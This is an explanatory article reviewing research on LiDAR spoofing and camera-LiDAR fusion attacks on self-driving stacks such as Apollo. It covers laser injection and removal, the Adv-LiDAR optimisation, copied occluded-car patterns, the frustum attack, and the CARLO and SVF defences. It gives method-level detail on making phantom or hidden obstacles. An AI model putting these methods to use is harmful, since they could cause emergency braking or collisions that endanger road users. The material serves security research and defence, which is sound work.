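# LiDAR spoofing and camera-LiDAR fusion attacks tested in full driving stacks

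## How a driving stack fuses camera and LiDAR data, and how attacks on it are tested

Self-driving cars sense their surroundings mainly with cameras, radar and LiDAR. A LiDAR measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses, and each sweep produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points that trace the surfaces around the car. It works by day or night but does not record colour. Cameras record colour and texture, which help distinguish a pedestrian from a post, but a single image does not measure depth directly. Most developers of highly automated cars therefore use multi-sensor fusion, in which software combines the data or detections from several sensors into one list of obstacles.

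Security researchers have found ways to corrupt that list from outside the car. In an injection attack, a laser aimed at the LiDAR adds false points to the point cloud, usually to make the software perceive an obstacle that does not exist, called a phantom obstacle. A removal attack makes the LiDAR lose the points of a real obstacle. Both laser attacks are commonly called LiDAR spoofing. An attacker can also leave an adversarial object on the road, which is a physical object with a shape or surface optimised to make detectors fail. A phantom obstacle can make a car brake hard in traffic, and a car can hit a real obstacle that has been hidden from it.

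Fusion seems like a natural defense against LiDAR spoofing, because fooling the LiDAR does not also fool the camera. Whether it prevents a crash depends on the whole driving stack, the software that runs from perception through tracking, prediction and planning to control. Most experiments on this question attack Apollo, an open-source stack that the Chinese company Baidu has also used to run robotaxis. Anyone can download and run all of Apollo, which is true of very few stacks as mature.

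### How a LiDAR measures distance

A LiDAR fires a short infrared pulse in a known direction, and a photodiode (a light-sensitive component) registers the echo. Light travels at a constant speed, so half of the round trip gives the distance:

distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

An obstacle 10 m away returns an echo after about 67 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and one 30 m away after 200 nanoseconds. A timing error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 cm. The LiDAR builds the point cloud by repeating the measurement at many vertical and horizontal angles.

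This basic measurement does not identify the source of the light. If a pulse of the right wavelength reaches the photodiode during the receiving window, the sensor converts its arrival time into a distance. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) worked with the Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating 16-beam LiDAR whose window lasts about 667 nanoseconds, enough for a range of 100 m. If an outside pulse arrives 67 nanoseconds into the window, the sensor records a point 10 m from the car in the direction the LiDAR is firing, even though nothing is there.

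Timing makes LiDAR spoofing difficult. An attacker who receives a LiDAR pulse and sends it back late can only create points farther away than the attacking device, because delay adds distance. Petit and colleagues demonstrated this in earlier work, as Cao and colleagues recount, and Shin and colleagues then placed points nearer than the device. Because the LiDAR fires at regular intervals, an attacker who knows the pattern can wait for a later firing and send a pulse that arrives early in the window when the sensor is listening for that firing's echo. The attack requires no contact with the car and doesn't alter the digital link between sensor and computer, so checking that link doesn't reveal it.

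### From the point cloud to the brakes

*3D Obstacle Perception*, a page of Apollo's documentation for an early version, describes how the software processes LiDAR points. A filter compares every point with a high-resolution map and keeps those on the drivable surface, which removes buildings and roadside trees. An attacker therefore gains little from faking an obstacle off the road.

The software next lays a grid of 512 by 512 cells over the ground, reaching 60 m from the LiDAR, and computes eight numbers for each cell. Four summarise the heights and reflected intensity of the points in the cell. The others are the number of points, the cell's direction and distance, and a flag for whether the cell holds any points. A neural network receives only these numbers, so it does not process the surface of the stalled car directly. Any points that an attacker's laser has added go into the same averages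 and counts as the real ones.

For every cell, the network estimates "objectness" (the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle), a confidence score, an object height, a class such as vehicle or pedestrian, and an offset that points towards the centre of the obstacle. A clustering step drops cells with an objectness below 0.5 and groups the rest by following their offsets. It then discards clusters that have an average confidence below 0.1 or fewer than three points. These permissive defaults suit a car that must not miss obstacles, but they filter out few phantom obstacles once the network has scored their cells as occupied.

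The remaining points form a cluster about the size of a car. Apollo fits a box around it and passes the box to the tracker, which links detections across successive sweeps. The tracker scores how much each old track differs from each new detection in position, direction, box size and number of points. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching method, finds the set of pairings with the smallest total difference. A Kalman filter, which blends a prediction from past motion with the new measurement, then estimates the stalled car's position and speed.

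Tracking matters to an attacker because it retains obstacles through short gaps in detection. According to *Apollo 感知模块核心算法详解*, an unofficial Chinese guide to the perception algorithms in recent versions of Apollo, the LiDAR tracker removes a track only after 0.3 seconds without a detection. Rotating LiDARs commonly make ten sweeps a second, so hiding the stalled car for one or two sweeps would not remove its track.

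Separate detectors process the camera images. According to Apollo's *Camera Perception*, version 7.0 added a model based on SMOKE. SMOKE estimates an object's 3D position and size from a single image. In version 3.5, the perception module could take input from up to five cameras, four LiDARs and two radars. The software fuses the tracks from the individual sensors into one final track list, according to Apollo's *Perception*.

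The stalled car is now an entry in a list of obstacles. The prediction module forecasts where each obstacle will go, and it forecasts that this one will stay where it is. Planning chooses a path and a speed and decides whether to stop, yield or change lanes, and control turns the plan into steering and braking commands. All of this has to happen while the approaching car still has room to stop. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives a braking distance of 7 m at 25 mph and up to about 35 m at 55 mph. These figures appear to assume full braking and no software delay. A car at 55 mph that first registers the obstacle at 30 m will hit it.

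### Which sensor Apollo's fusion follows

Apollo uses object-level fusion, in which each sensor's detector runs separately and rules or filters merge the detected objects. The early documentation describes only the merging of LiDAR with radar. The software first looks for detections with the same track number as before. It compares the rest with objects already on the fused list by straight-line distance, and the Hungarian algorithm again pairs them. A matched detection updates its object through a Kalman filter. An unmatched detection adds a new object, and an object stays on the list as long as at least one sensor's result for it survives. LiDAR results trigger each round of fusion, while radar results wait in a cache. Apart from this difference, the early design comes close to accepting an obstacle that any single sensor detects.

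Recent versions add the camera and weigh the evidence more finely. *Apollo 感知模块核心算法详解* describes a matching step that uses velocity and shape as well as position, followed by four modules that separately update each fused track's motion, shape, type and existence. The type and existence modules use Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of combining evidence that can assign some of the weight to "unknown" instead of splitting it all among the options, as ordinary probabilities must.

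The weights depend on what the stack is estimating. For an object's type, the front camera has a reliability of 0.95 and the 64-beam LiDAR has 0.5, so if the camera's detector classes an object as a pedestrian and the LiDAR's classes it as a vehicle, the stack will usually use the camera's label. This is sensible because texture distinguishes one type from another, but it doesn't give the camera comparable influence over whether the stack treats the object as present.

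The existence module handles that, along with a final gate that decides which tracks reach the planner. *Apollo 感知模块核心算法详解* gives a default existence threshold of 0.7 and a "minimum camera publish distance" of 50 m. If this last setting does what its name suggests, a track supported only by the camera does not reach the planner when it is closer than 50 m, and nearly all braking happens within that distance. The camera could then correctly detect a stalled car that an attacker had removed from the point cloud, and the planner would still not receive it. A company deploying Apollo can change these defaults, but they are a reason to be careful about assuming that a camera will make up for an attack on the LiDAR.

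Apollo also lets developers replace the whole fusion step. According to Apollo's *How to add a new fusion system*, a replacement starts from a list of "main sensors" and must return a single list of fused objects, but its developer decides how to combine the detections. Autoware.AI, the other open-source stack that the early studies attacked, merges detections by hard-coded matching and priority rules as well. Cao and colleagues suggest in the 2021 paper that industry likes such rules because engineers can replace one detector without changing the others, trace a mistake to its source, and write safety rules directly into the code.

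In learned fusion, by contrast, one neural network combines camera and LiDAR features and outputs objects only at the end. Intel's *Sensor Fusion for Traffic Management* lets users choose between two complementary pipelines, one that fuses tracks after detection and one built on BEVFusion, a network that merges camera and LiDAR features before detection with the aim of higher accuracy. Training sets the weight of each sensor in a learned network, so a tester cannot look up engineer-set values such as 0.95 or 50 m. The only way to learn how the network behaves when one input is false is to feed it false inputs.

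In *HydraFusion*, Malawade, Mortlock and Al Faruque criticize fixed fusion designs for reasons unrelated to attackers. They blame rigid fusion for poor perception in bad weather, in low light and when a sensor is obstructed, and they propose a system that selects how to fuse according to the driving context.

### The argument for fusion as a defence

The strongest argument for fusion as a defence is that an attack on one sensor leaves the others with correct data about the obstacle. As long as the attacker has not reached every sensor, there is always some fusion rule that would follow the intact ones and return the right answer. Cao and colleagues report in 2021 that researchers widely held this view and recommended fusion as a general defence against the attacks then known. They challenged the premise that one sensor would stay intact by using a printed traffic cone that both the camera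 and the LiDAR missed.

Even if the attacker can reach only the LiDAR, the argument has another gap, and I think this one is more interesting.

For every attack, some fusion rule gives the right answer, but the rule varies with the attack. The car has to use one rule, chosen in advance, without knowing which sensor is under attack or whether the attack is faking an object or hiding one.

Suppose the camera and LiDAR detectors each miss a real object with probability 0.1 and report a false one with probability 0.01, and their errors are independent. A simple "either" rule accepts an obstacle if at least one sensor reports it. It misses a real object only when both detectors do, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and accepts a phantom with probability 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. A simple "both" rule accepts an obstacle only if both sensors report it, so it misses a real object with probability 1 −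 0.9² = 0.19 and accepts a phantom with probability 0.01² = 0.0001.

If an attacker fully controls the LiDAR's detections, every injected phantom gets through under "either", because a LiDAR detection alone is enough. An object hidden from the LiDAR stays on the list unless the camera also misses it. Under "both", 99 in 100 phantoms are rejected because the camera doesn't detect them, but every object hidden from the LiDAR is lost, because the rule also requires a LiDAR detection.

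| | "Either" rule | "Both" rule |
|---|---|---|
| No attack: real object missed | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| No attack: phantom accepted | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| LiDAR under attack: hidden object missed | 0.1 | 1 |
| LiDAR under attack: injected phantom accepted | 1 | 0.01 |

A fixed rule for combining two sensors therefore protects against one kind of attack but leaves the car more vulnerable to the other. Weights and thresholds like Apollo's reduce this tradeoff but don't remove it. When only one sensor detects an obstacle, the software must still act on one of the two readings, and an attacker who knows which one can choose an attack that exploits it.

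A designer might settle on "either" and accept the phantoms, because missing a real obstacle ends in a collision, while a phantom only makes the car brake. This reasoning has some merit, but sudden braking can injure passengers or cause a collision from behind, and a car is not much use if anyone at the roadside can stop it at will.

Adding a third sensor works better. Suppose a radar has the same error rates as the other two sensors, and the stack accepts whatever at least two of the three report. Without an attack, this rule misses a real object with probability 0.028 and accepts a phantom with probability about 0.0003. If an attacker controls the LiDAR, the rule misses an object the attacker tries to hide with probability 0.19 and accepts a phantom with probability about 0.02. Both probabilities are still far below 1, so a majority vote protects against both hidden objects and phantoms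 when only one sensor is attacked. However, real radars do not have the same error rates, since their coarse resolution makes them poor at classifying objects.

All of these numbers assume that the camera and LiDAR detectors fail independently, which is doubtful. Fog degrades both sensors, and an unusual object may be missing from the training data of both detectors. If an attacker can design one object to defeat both detectors at once, their errors coincide, and multiplying their separate failure probabilities gives no useful estimate of the chance that both fail.

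### Detector tests, replay tests and closed-loop tests

Researchers measure attacks at three levels. A detector test feeds manipulated data to the perception model and measures the attack success rate, the share of frames or scenes in which the detector makes the error the attacker wants. Much of the work uses KITTI, a public collection of camera images and point clouds recorded on German roads. In their 2021 study, Cao and colleagues rendered their objects into 100 single-frame KITTI scenes and counted a success only if the LiDAR model and the camera model both missed the object. This criterion is strict because no rule for merging the two outputs could recover an object that both models missed. However, a single-frame test leaves out the tracker, so it cannot show whether the error lasts long enough to matter.

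A replay test runs more of the stack on recorded sensor data. Researchers add the attack to the recording and observe what the planner decides. Cao and colleagues did this in 2019 with driving data that Baidu's Apollo team had released. The method is limited because the recording is fixed. If the software brakes, the next frame still comes from a car that did not brake.

In a closed-loop test, run in a simulator or on a road, the car's actions change its next sensor inputs. For example, braking slows the car's approach to an obstacle, which gives the detectors more frames and new angles. A detector error does not always lead to a crash, and only closed-loop tests let researchers measure the collision rate, which is the share of driving runs that end in one.

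Results also depend on how much the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses knowledge of the target model's internals, such as its structure and parameters, while a black-box attack does not. Open-source stacks make white-box attacks easy to study. Against a company's private software, an attacker would have to reverse-engineer the model first or hope that an attack built for another model also works on it.

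Four software tools recur in the experiments. Sim-control is a feature of Apollo that moves a virtual car along the path the planner produces. It generates no camera images or point clouds, so researchers pair it with recorded data. LGSVL, an open-source simulator from LG, renders a road scene and sends raw camera and LiDAR data to Apollo or Autoware, which makes closed-loop tests of the full stack possible. CARLA is another open-source simulator with its own virtual towns, traffic and sensors, and researchers use it with both complete stacks and stand-alone driving models. Autoware is a driving stack like Apollo. The older studies attacked its first generation, Autoware.AI, which was scheduled to enter maintenance mode at the end of 2020, according to the Autoware Foundation's *End-of-Life dates for Autoware.AI*.

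LG suspended active development of LGSVL, by then called SVL Simulator, on January 1, 2022, and promised to try to keep the simulator's website running until at least June 30 of that year. The company had moved its engineers to work of more strategic importance to its business, according to minutes of the Autoware Foundation (2022), and it also gave up its membership of the foundation. The shutdown was more disruptive than an end to updates alone would have been, because the simulator needs an online service that tells it which maps and vehicles to load and where to download them.

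Volunteers provided *SORA SVL*, a local substitute for that service, which lets researchers keep using the last version of the simulator. Others connect Apollo to CARLA through bridge software written outside Baidu. It is unclear how many Apollo testers use each. When Cao and colleagues ran their closed-loop test for the 2021 paper, the newest Apollo version that LGSVL supported was 5.0, which had the same camera and LiDAR models as 5.5, the current version at the time. Apollo has since added newer LiDAR detectors, including CenterPoint and PointPillars, and a collision rate measured on version 5.0 can't be applied to them without a new test.

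## Laser-injected phantom obstacles in Apollo, 2019-2020

The earliest laser attacks on car LiDARs created fake points, but nobody had shown that driving software would treat them as an obstacle. In 2015, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues described laboratory attacks on the ibeo LUX 3, a LiDAR that scans in four layers, in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*. They used equipment costing less than 60 US dollars and no knowledge of the sensor's internals. By sending the LiDAR's own pulses back late, they made it register a wall-like shape, and by repeating the signal they made several copies. They warned that using fake obstacles to trigger emergency braking on a large scale could seriously disrupt traffic.

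All of these points lay farther away than the attacker's device. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Illusion and Dazzle*, called this a critical limitation, because the attacker would be a nearer and more threatening obstacle than the fake wall. Their method for placing nearer points, which they tested on the Velodyne VLP-16, works only if the LiDAR sends identical or at least predictable pulses. They found no LiDAR for automated driving whose specification mentioned random pulses.

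Shin and colleagues also made real objects disappear by shining a strong light at the LiDAR's own wavelength into the sensor. The light saturates the receiver, so it no longer responds to echoes from real objects. A weak light created many scattered fake points instead. Because the VLP-16 rotates, saturation blinds only a fan-shaped sector in the direction of the light. However, light that hit the curved cover glass at an angle also produced fake points in other directions, probably through refraction or reflection. An attacker in the next lane could in principle use this to put fake points directly in front of the victim's car.

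### Why replayed points did not become an obstacle

Cao and colleagues began their 2019 study by reproducing this attack on the same LiDAR model. The earlier equipment could create at most 10 fake points, all in one horizontal line. Their improved version covered all 16 of the LiDAR's vertical angles and about 8 degrees horizontally, and created around 100 points, of which about 60 near the centre of the beam appeared reliably. They did the laser work indoors, then digitally added the fake points to point clouds that Baidu's Apollo team had recorded on roads in Sunnyvale, California.

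The researchers first replayed the fake points unchanged, using both their own recordings and those from the 2017 study. They then placed their pattern at 100 different angles around the car, and finally generated 100 random patterns of 160 points each at distances of 4 to 6 m. Apollo detected no obstacle in any of these tests.

Cao and colleagues attributed this to the small size of the patterns. A real car 7 m ahead spans much more than 8 degrees and returns far more points. The Apollo recordings also came from a 64-beam LiDAR, which scans its vertical angles in about the same time as a 16-beam model. The attacker's laser cannot fire fast enough to reach the additional beams, so the fake looks even sparser compared with real objects on a denser LiDAR.

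The number of points cannot be the whole explanation, though. The random patterns all failed with 160 points each, while well-placed patterns of 60 points later succeeded in about three-quarters of frames.

### Searching for a pattern that Apollo accepts

To find those patterns, Cao and colleagues developed Adv-LiDAR, a white-box attack that uses an optimiser to adjust the fake points. It treats a recorded pattern as one piece and changes it in three ways: it rotates the pattern around the LiDAR by an angle θ, moves it along the line of sight by a distance τ, and multiplies its heights by a factor s. If the pattern starts out lined up with the x axis, each point (x, y, z) moves to:

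x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ + τ

y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ

z′ = s × z

These three changes roughly match what the laser can do. The attacker sets a point's distance by adjusting the delay of a pulse, its height by choosing which of the LiDAR's beams to spoof, and its horizontal angle by moving the device around the LiDAR. Restricting the search to these changes keeps the optimiser from generating a pattern that no laser could produce.

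The optimiser must also predict how the fake points will change the values Apollo computes for each grid cell. Of these values, only the point counts can simply be added together. Suppose a cell contains three ground points with an average height of 0.1 m, and the laser adds two points at 1.1 m. The count rises to 5, the maximum height becomes 1.1 m, and the average height becomes (3 × 0.1 + 2 × 1.1) / 5 = 0.5 m. Cao and colleagues wrote the rules for combining real and fake values as a differentiable function, so the optimiser can calculate how a small change in θ, τ or s would affect the network's output.

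The quantity that the optimiser minimises, the loss, comes from Apollo's own filters:

loss = sum over all cells of (1 − objectness × positiveness) × weight

Positiveness is the network's confidence score. Each cell's weight in the loss is highest where the attacker wants the phantom obstacle and falls off along a Gaussian curve. A phantom needs both high objectness and high positiveness to pass Apollo's filters. A target cell with an objectness of 0.3 and a positiveness of 0.2 contributes 0.94 times its weight to the loss, but a cell with values of 0.9 and 0.8 contributes only 0.28 times its weight.

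Standard optimisation worked poorly on this problem. Cao and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation and distance and found a surface that was almost flat overall but covered in small bumps. An optimiser taking small steps gets stuck in the nearest dip, and one taking large steps follows slopes that point in the wrong direction. The researchers therefore worked out which rotations and distances would put the pattern in the target area, sampled evenly spaced values of each, and started a separate optimisation from every combination. The sampling finds promising regions, and the optimiser refines the pattern within them.

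### What the optimised patterns achieved

Cao and colleagues tested the attack on 300 frames from a single 30-second recording. They counted an attack as successful if Apollo detected an obstacle 2 to 8 m in front of the car. Sampling raised the average success rate across patterns of 20, 40 and 60 points from 18.9% to 43.3%. The success rate was about 75% with 60 points, the number their laser could reliably create.

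The reported size of this improvement varies. The paper gives it as 2.65-fold, but the two averages give a factor of about 2.3. The paper's introduction and the project page, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based AV Perception*, both put the success rate without sampling at 30%. The 75% figure for 60 points is the same throughout.

Apollo classified every successful phantom as a vehicle, even though the loss does not ask for any particular class.

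To test whether a phantom would last, Cao and colleagues added each successful pattern, unchanged, to the next 15 frames, about 1.5 seconds of driving. With 60 points, the attack's success rate over those frames averaged above 75%. Apollo's recent tracker drops an object after 0.3 seconds without a detection, so it would lose the phantom after about three misses in a row. At a 25% miss rate, the chance of missing in any given three sweeps would be about 1.6% if the misses were independent. They probably aren't, because neighbouring frames are similar, but the result suggests that an established phantom could survive tracking. The test excluded frames in which the attack failed from the start.

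They also checked whether the laser had to reproduce a pattern exactly. They recorded five more versions of the fake points and applied the same rotation, shift and height change to each. The success rate was 87% with 20 points, 82% with 40 and 90% with 60.

So few injected points are enough partly because Apollo also includes real points in the phantom obstacle. In one case, 20 injected points produced an obstacle containing 283 points, so more than 90% of its points came from real laser reflections, mainly off the road. Apollo flattens the point cloud into a grid viewed from above, which discards much of the height information. Once the network marks a cell as part of an obstacle, ground points in that cell can be included too. Cao and colleagues suggested filtering out ground reflections beforehand and either abandoning the flattened grid or adding features that preserve more height information.

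### Braking hard and staying at a green light

Cao and colleagues then fed sequences of successful fake point clouds into Apollo 3.0 and observed its driving decisions in Sim-control. In the emergency-brake case, a phantom appeared close in front of a moving car. Apollo stopped the virtual car, taking it from 43 km/h to 0 within one second. Apollo can overtake obstacles, but only from a minimum distance that depends on their relative speed, and this phantom was too close.

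Stopping from 43 km/h in one second requires a deceleration of about 12 m/s², or 1.2 g, which is more than ordinary tyres usually achieve on a dry road. Sim-control has no physics engine, so the speed curve shows the motion Apollo planned, not how a real car would have stopped. The simulation also had no following car. The result is good evidence that a phantom can cause Apollo to decide on an emergency stop, but it provides no collision rate.

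In the freezing case, the phantom appeared while the car was waiting at a red light. When the light turned green, the car stayed where it was because the phantom was closer than the 15 m that Apollo needs by default to steer around a stationary obstacle. This attack is probably easier to carry out than the emergency-brake attack because the attacker can keep the laser on a stationary LiDAR for as long as necessary. It would block traffic without requiring a crash.

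Both cases start from point clouds that had already fooled the detector, so they test only the last part of the attack. Cao and colleagues did not aim a laser at a moving car. They acknowledged that this would require high precision and that only road tests could show whether it was feasible.

The attack also targeted LiDAR perception alone, so it could not show whether a camera would have prevented the stop. Cao and colleagues recommended sensor fusion as a defence. They thought it would make an attack considerably harder, but cautioned that it needs most of the sensors to work correctly. Their other suggestions included LiDARs that fire in an unpredictable pattern and LiDARs that accept light from a narrower angle, though the narrower angle would reduce the sensor's range and sensitivity. They did not test any of these defences.

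### Copying hidden and distant cars

Adv-LiDAR left open why a network would accept 60 points as a nearby car. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) noted that a real car 5 to 8 m ahead spans about 15 degrees and has about 2,000 points in KITTI's 64-beam point clouds.

Real cars can also return very few points. If another vehicle blocks most of a car, the LiDAR records only the visible part. The beams also spread out with distance, so the number that hit a car falls roughly with the square of its distance. A car with 2,000 points at 6 m would have about 80 at 30 m. A useful detector has to recognise both partly hidden and distant cars. Sun and colleagues suspected that detectors would still recognise the same few points after someone moved them to a place where a real car would return many more.

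They tested this with 100 KITTI scenes containing a partly hidden car. They cut out the car's points and moved them to 5 to 8 m ahead, with nothing in front of them to explain the missing parts. Apollo 5.0's detector, PointPillars and PointRCNN all reported a car at the new position in every scene, and the confidence score changed by less than 10% in 99.5% of cases. They repeated the test with 100 cars more than 30 m away. The three detectors again found every car, and confidence changed by less than 7.5% in 99.5% of cases. One partly hidden car, moved to 6 m, had 38 points and spanned less than 5 degrees.

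The weakness involving partly hidden cars arises because detectors learn to infer a whole car from its visible part, but convolutional networks mainly relate features that are close together. A hidden car may be many metres behind the vehicle that blocks it, so the network learns to recognise the fragment without learning that something must be hiding the rest. The weakness involving distant cars arises because designers want a detector to recognise a car wherever it appears. PointRCNN measures each candidate's points from the candidate's own centre, and the feature maps of Apollo 5.0 contain no location information. The older Apollo network received each cell's direction and distance, but Adv-LiDAR still fooled it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge in their conference slides that the missing occlusion check only partly explains why spoofing succeeds.

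This weakness allows a black-box attack, because the attacker can copy the points of a hidden or distant car without querying the target model. Sun and colleagues built 100 patterns from hidden cars in KITTI and another 100 by simulating laser beams hitting a 3D model of a car. They shifted every point onto the path of an actual LiDAR beam and removed any that their laser could not produce. By then their equipment could reliably create up to 200 points across 10 degrees. They added the patterns digitally to about 15,000 KITTI point clouds.

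With more than 60 points, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time on all three detectors. The success rate levelled off at around 85% above 80 points, although the paper elsewhere reports more than 95% at the 200-point limit. Patterns from the simulated car worked about as well as those from real cars, so an attacker does not need a collection of suitable recordings.

| | Apollo 5.0 | PointPillars | PointRCNN |
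|---|---|---|---|
| How the detector represents the point cloud | Grid viewed from above | Vertical columns | Individual points |
| Success with about 60 simulated points | Above 80% | 83.6% | 88.3% |
| Success after retraining with fake cars | Not tested | 70.1% | 79.7% |
| Success with two patterns recorded from a LiDAR | 87.7% | 98.1% | 74.9% |

For the last row, Sun and colleagues fired two patterns, one of 140 points and one of 47, at a real LiDAR in their laboratory and added the recorded points to KITTI scenes. Two patterns are too few to rank the detectors, but they show that this kind of attack can work despite the inaccuracy of real equipment. Their laser could place points only to within about 10 cm, but in simulation the attack still succeeded around 70% of the time with errors of that size.

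By contrast, Adv-LiDAR did not transfer to other models. Sun and colleagues optimised 20 patterns that fooled Apollo 5.0, but none fooled PointPillars or PointRCNN. They also repeated the blind attack, which worked much better on Apollo 5.0 than on the other two detectors. In 2019, blind patterns had failed completely against what the slides identify as Apollo 2.5's model. The new laser could create more points, so it is unclear how much of the change since 2019 came from the detector.

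Sun and colleagues also attacked PointPillars and PointRCNN at successive stages of training, and the attack worked better as the detectors became more accurate. Adding fake cars to the training data lowered the attack's success rate somewhat, but it also reduced accuracy on the most heavily hidden real cars by over 10%, the same tradeoff that comes with a simple fusion rule.

All of these are single-frame detector tests, and for the effect on driving Sun and colleagues rely on the Sim-control cases from 2019.

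### CARLO: checking whether lasers pass through the car

A sparse fake car can be detected because most laser beams pass through it and hit whatever is behind it, whereas a real car blocks them. Sun and colleagues used this difference to build CARLO, which runs after an existing detector and removes cars that the beams appear to pass through. It doesn't require retraining the detector or access to its internals.

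CARLO's more thorough test divides the space in a detected car's box into cubes 25 cm wide. Every cube that a beam crosses before reaching its recorded point must be empty. CARLO then calculates:

f = empty cubes in the box / all cubes in the box

The value of f is small for a real car, because the beams stop at its surface or at an obstacle in front of it, and large for a fake one. Sun and colleagues compared real cars from KITTI with 600 simulated fakes and found no overlap in f, but the calculation took about 100 milliseconds per car, which is too slow for a busy road.

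A quicker test looks only at the points in the wedge of space that the box occupies from the LiDAR's viewpoint:

g = points behind the box / all points in the wedge

If 70 of 100 points in the wedge lie behind a supposed car, g is 0.7, and most of the beams must have gone through it. Calculating g takes about 5 milliseconds, but ground points make real and fake cars harder to tell apart. CARLO therefore uses g to classify the clear cases and calculates f only for the rest, at an average of 8.5 milliseconds per car.

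CARLO reduced the average attack success rate from about 80% to 5.5%, and kept it below 9.5% even for the strongest attacks. Adv-LiDAR's success rate on Apollo 5.0 fell from over 95% to under 5%. Sun and colleagues also designed an attack to evade CARLO by shrinking the detected box so that it would contain less empty space. This fairly limited attempt failed because it only moved existing patterns, which hardly changes the size of the box. The frustum attack of 2022 later evaded CARLO by a different method.

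CARLO rejects few real cars. At least 99.5% of the objects it removed were fakes, and detection accuracy rose slightly because it also removed ordinary detector errors, such as a flower bed classified as a vehicle. The real cars it wrongly removed were all at least 40 m away, and Sun and colleagues considered them irrelevant to immediate driving decisions. That is reasonable at city speeds, but at 55 mph a car needs about 35 m to brake, so the software would have only about 0.2 seconds to re-detect a stationary car 40 m ahead.

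CARLO also cannot restore a car that a removal attack has hidden, because it examines only the cars that the detector has reported.

### SVF: adding the LiDAR's own viewpoint

Sun and colleagues also tried to build the occlusion check into the detector. Most detectors process the points in a top-down view or in 3D space, where a hidden car and the vehicle in front of it are far apart. From the LiDAR's viewpoint, the two are next to each other, so a network has a better chance of learning how one blocks the other. The points of a sparse fake car also look scattered from this viewpoint, with the background visible between them.

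Some existing networks already combined this front view with 3D features. Sun and colleagues rebuilt two of them, MV3D and MVF, using only LiDAR data, and the attack succeeded as often as it did against ordinary PointPillars. When they set the front-view features to zero, accuracy fell only slightly. The networks had learned to rely mostly on the 3D features, although the front view could have exposed the fake obstacle. Both sets of features came from the same LiDAR, so this did not test camera-LiDAR fusion, but it shows that a network given a second source of evidence may make little use of it.

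Their own design, sequential view fusion (SVF), forces the model to use the front view. One network first processes that view and scores each point by how likely it is to belong to a vehicle. SVF then attaches the scores to the points and feeds them to a 3D detector.

SVF reduced the average attack success rate to about 2.3%, and the rate for the strongest attacks to below 4.5%. It also lowered average precision on KITTI's moderately difficult cars, from 76.87% to 74.12% for PointPillars and from 78.58% to 76.56% for PointRCNN. Sun and colleagues could not retrain Apollo's model in the same way, so they tested the front-view network separately on Adv-LiDAR's patterns. The network's scores for the fake points averaged below 0.08, compared with about 0.73 for real vehicles. A new attack aimed at this network did not raise the score to 0.2.

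Both defences work only if the attacker cannot inject enough points to fill in the surface of a car. Sun and colleagues expected both to fail if a laser could inject around 1,500 well-placed points, because the fake would then resemble a real car in the features that the defences measure. On their project page, *The Phantom of LiDAR-based Perception* (2020), they wrote that injecting a large number of points would not be practical in the near future, but later spoofers injected far more than the 200 points they had assumed. They advised braking for a fake that software could no longer distinguish from a real car, which would give the attacker the emergency stop that the phantom was meant to cause.

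## The frustum attack on camera-LiDAR fusion, 2022

The laser attacks of 2019 and 2020 fooled perception systems that used only LiDAR, and Cao and colleagues recommended sensor fusion as a defence without testing it. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. Adding a camera blocked most phantoms in empty space but not those placed in line with a real car, a placement the researchers named the frustum attack.

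The attacker in the 2022 study aims a laser at the LiDAR, cannot affect the camera, and knows nothing about the victim's software. The laser can add at most 200 points to the LiDAR's data, the most that Sun and colleagues had achieved in 2020.

The researchers attacked three LiDAR-only detectors (PointPillars, PointRCNN and PIXOR) and five systems that also use a camera. Frustum-PointNet and Frustum-ConvNet use cascaded fusion, in which a camera detector draws a box around each car in the image and a second network searches for a 3D object only among the LiDAR points inside that box. AVOD and EPNet use learned fusion, and Apollo uses object-level fusion.

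### Phantoms where the camera detects nothing

Hallyburton and colleagues first repeated Sun and colleagues' black-box attack with 10 to 200 points copied from partly hidden cars. They call this attack naive because the attacker ignores what the camera records at the phantom's position. With 60 or more points, it succeeded at a consistently high rate against all three LiDAR-only detectors.

Without any added defence, Frustum-PointNet, Frustum-ConvNet and AVOD generally accepted fewer than 5% of the same phantoms, and some models accepted fewer than 1%. The two frustum models resisted the attack because their 3D network receives the fake points only if the camera detector draws a box around the phantom. AVOD has no such filter, so its resistance presumably comes from having learned which image features accompany a real car.

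EPNet remained vulnerable even though it also uses camera images. Hallyburton and colleagues attribute this to its general tendency to report cars. On KITTI data without any attack, nearly 40% of its detections were false, and it produced 2.2 times as many false detections as AVOD. Adding a camera therefore helps only to the extent that the fusion model allows image data to override LiDAR data.

The cascades' resistance has the same drawback as that of the "both" rule, because the LiDAR network cannot find a real car that the camera detector misses. The study also gives no naive-attack result for Apollo, its only complete driving stack, which makes the later Apollo experiment harder to interpret.

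### Why a camera box leaves the distance open

A camera flattens a 3D scene into a 2D image. In the standard model of a camera, a point that lies X metres to the side, Y metres up and Z metres ahead appears at these image coordinates:

u = f × X / Z

v = f × Y / Z

Here f is the focal length in pixels. Doubling X, Y and Z together leaves u and v unchanged, so every point along a straight line from the camera lands on the same pixel. A box in the image therefore corresponds to a pyramid of space that starts at the camera and widens with distance. Cutting off the tip of the pyramid leaves a frustum.

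A car 1.8 m wide and 30 m ahead fills an angle of 2 × arctan(0.9 / 30), or about 3.4 degrees. The frustum around it is 0.6 m wide at a distance of 10 m and 2.4 m wide at 40 m. Fake LiDAR points anywhere inside the frustum project into the camera's box around the real car. If the fusion software checks only whether a LiDAR object has a matching camera detection, the detection of the real car counts as a match for the fake object.

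The match is imperfect because a real car 10 m away would span about 10 degrees and look three times as wide as the box. Software that has learned the usual size of cars can get some information about distance from an image. The frustum attack exploits fusion models that make too little use of this information.

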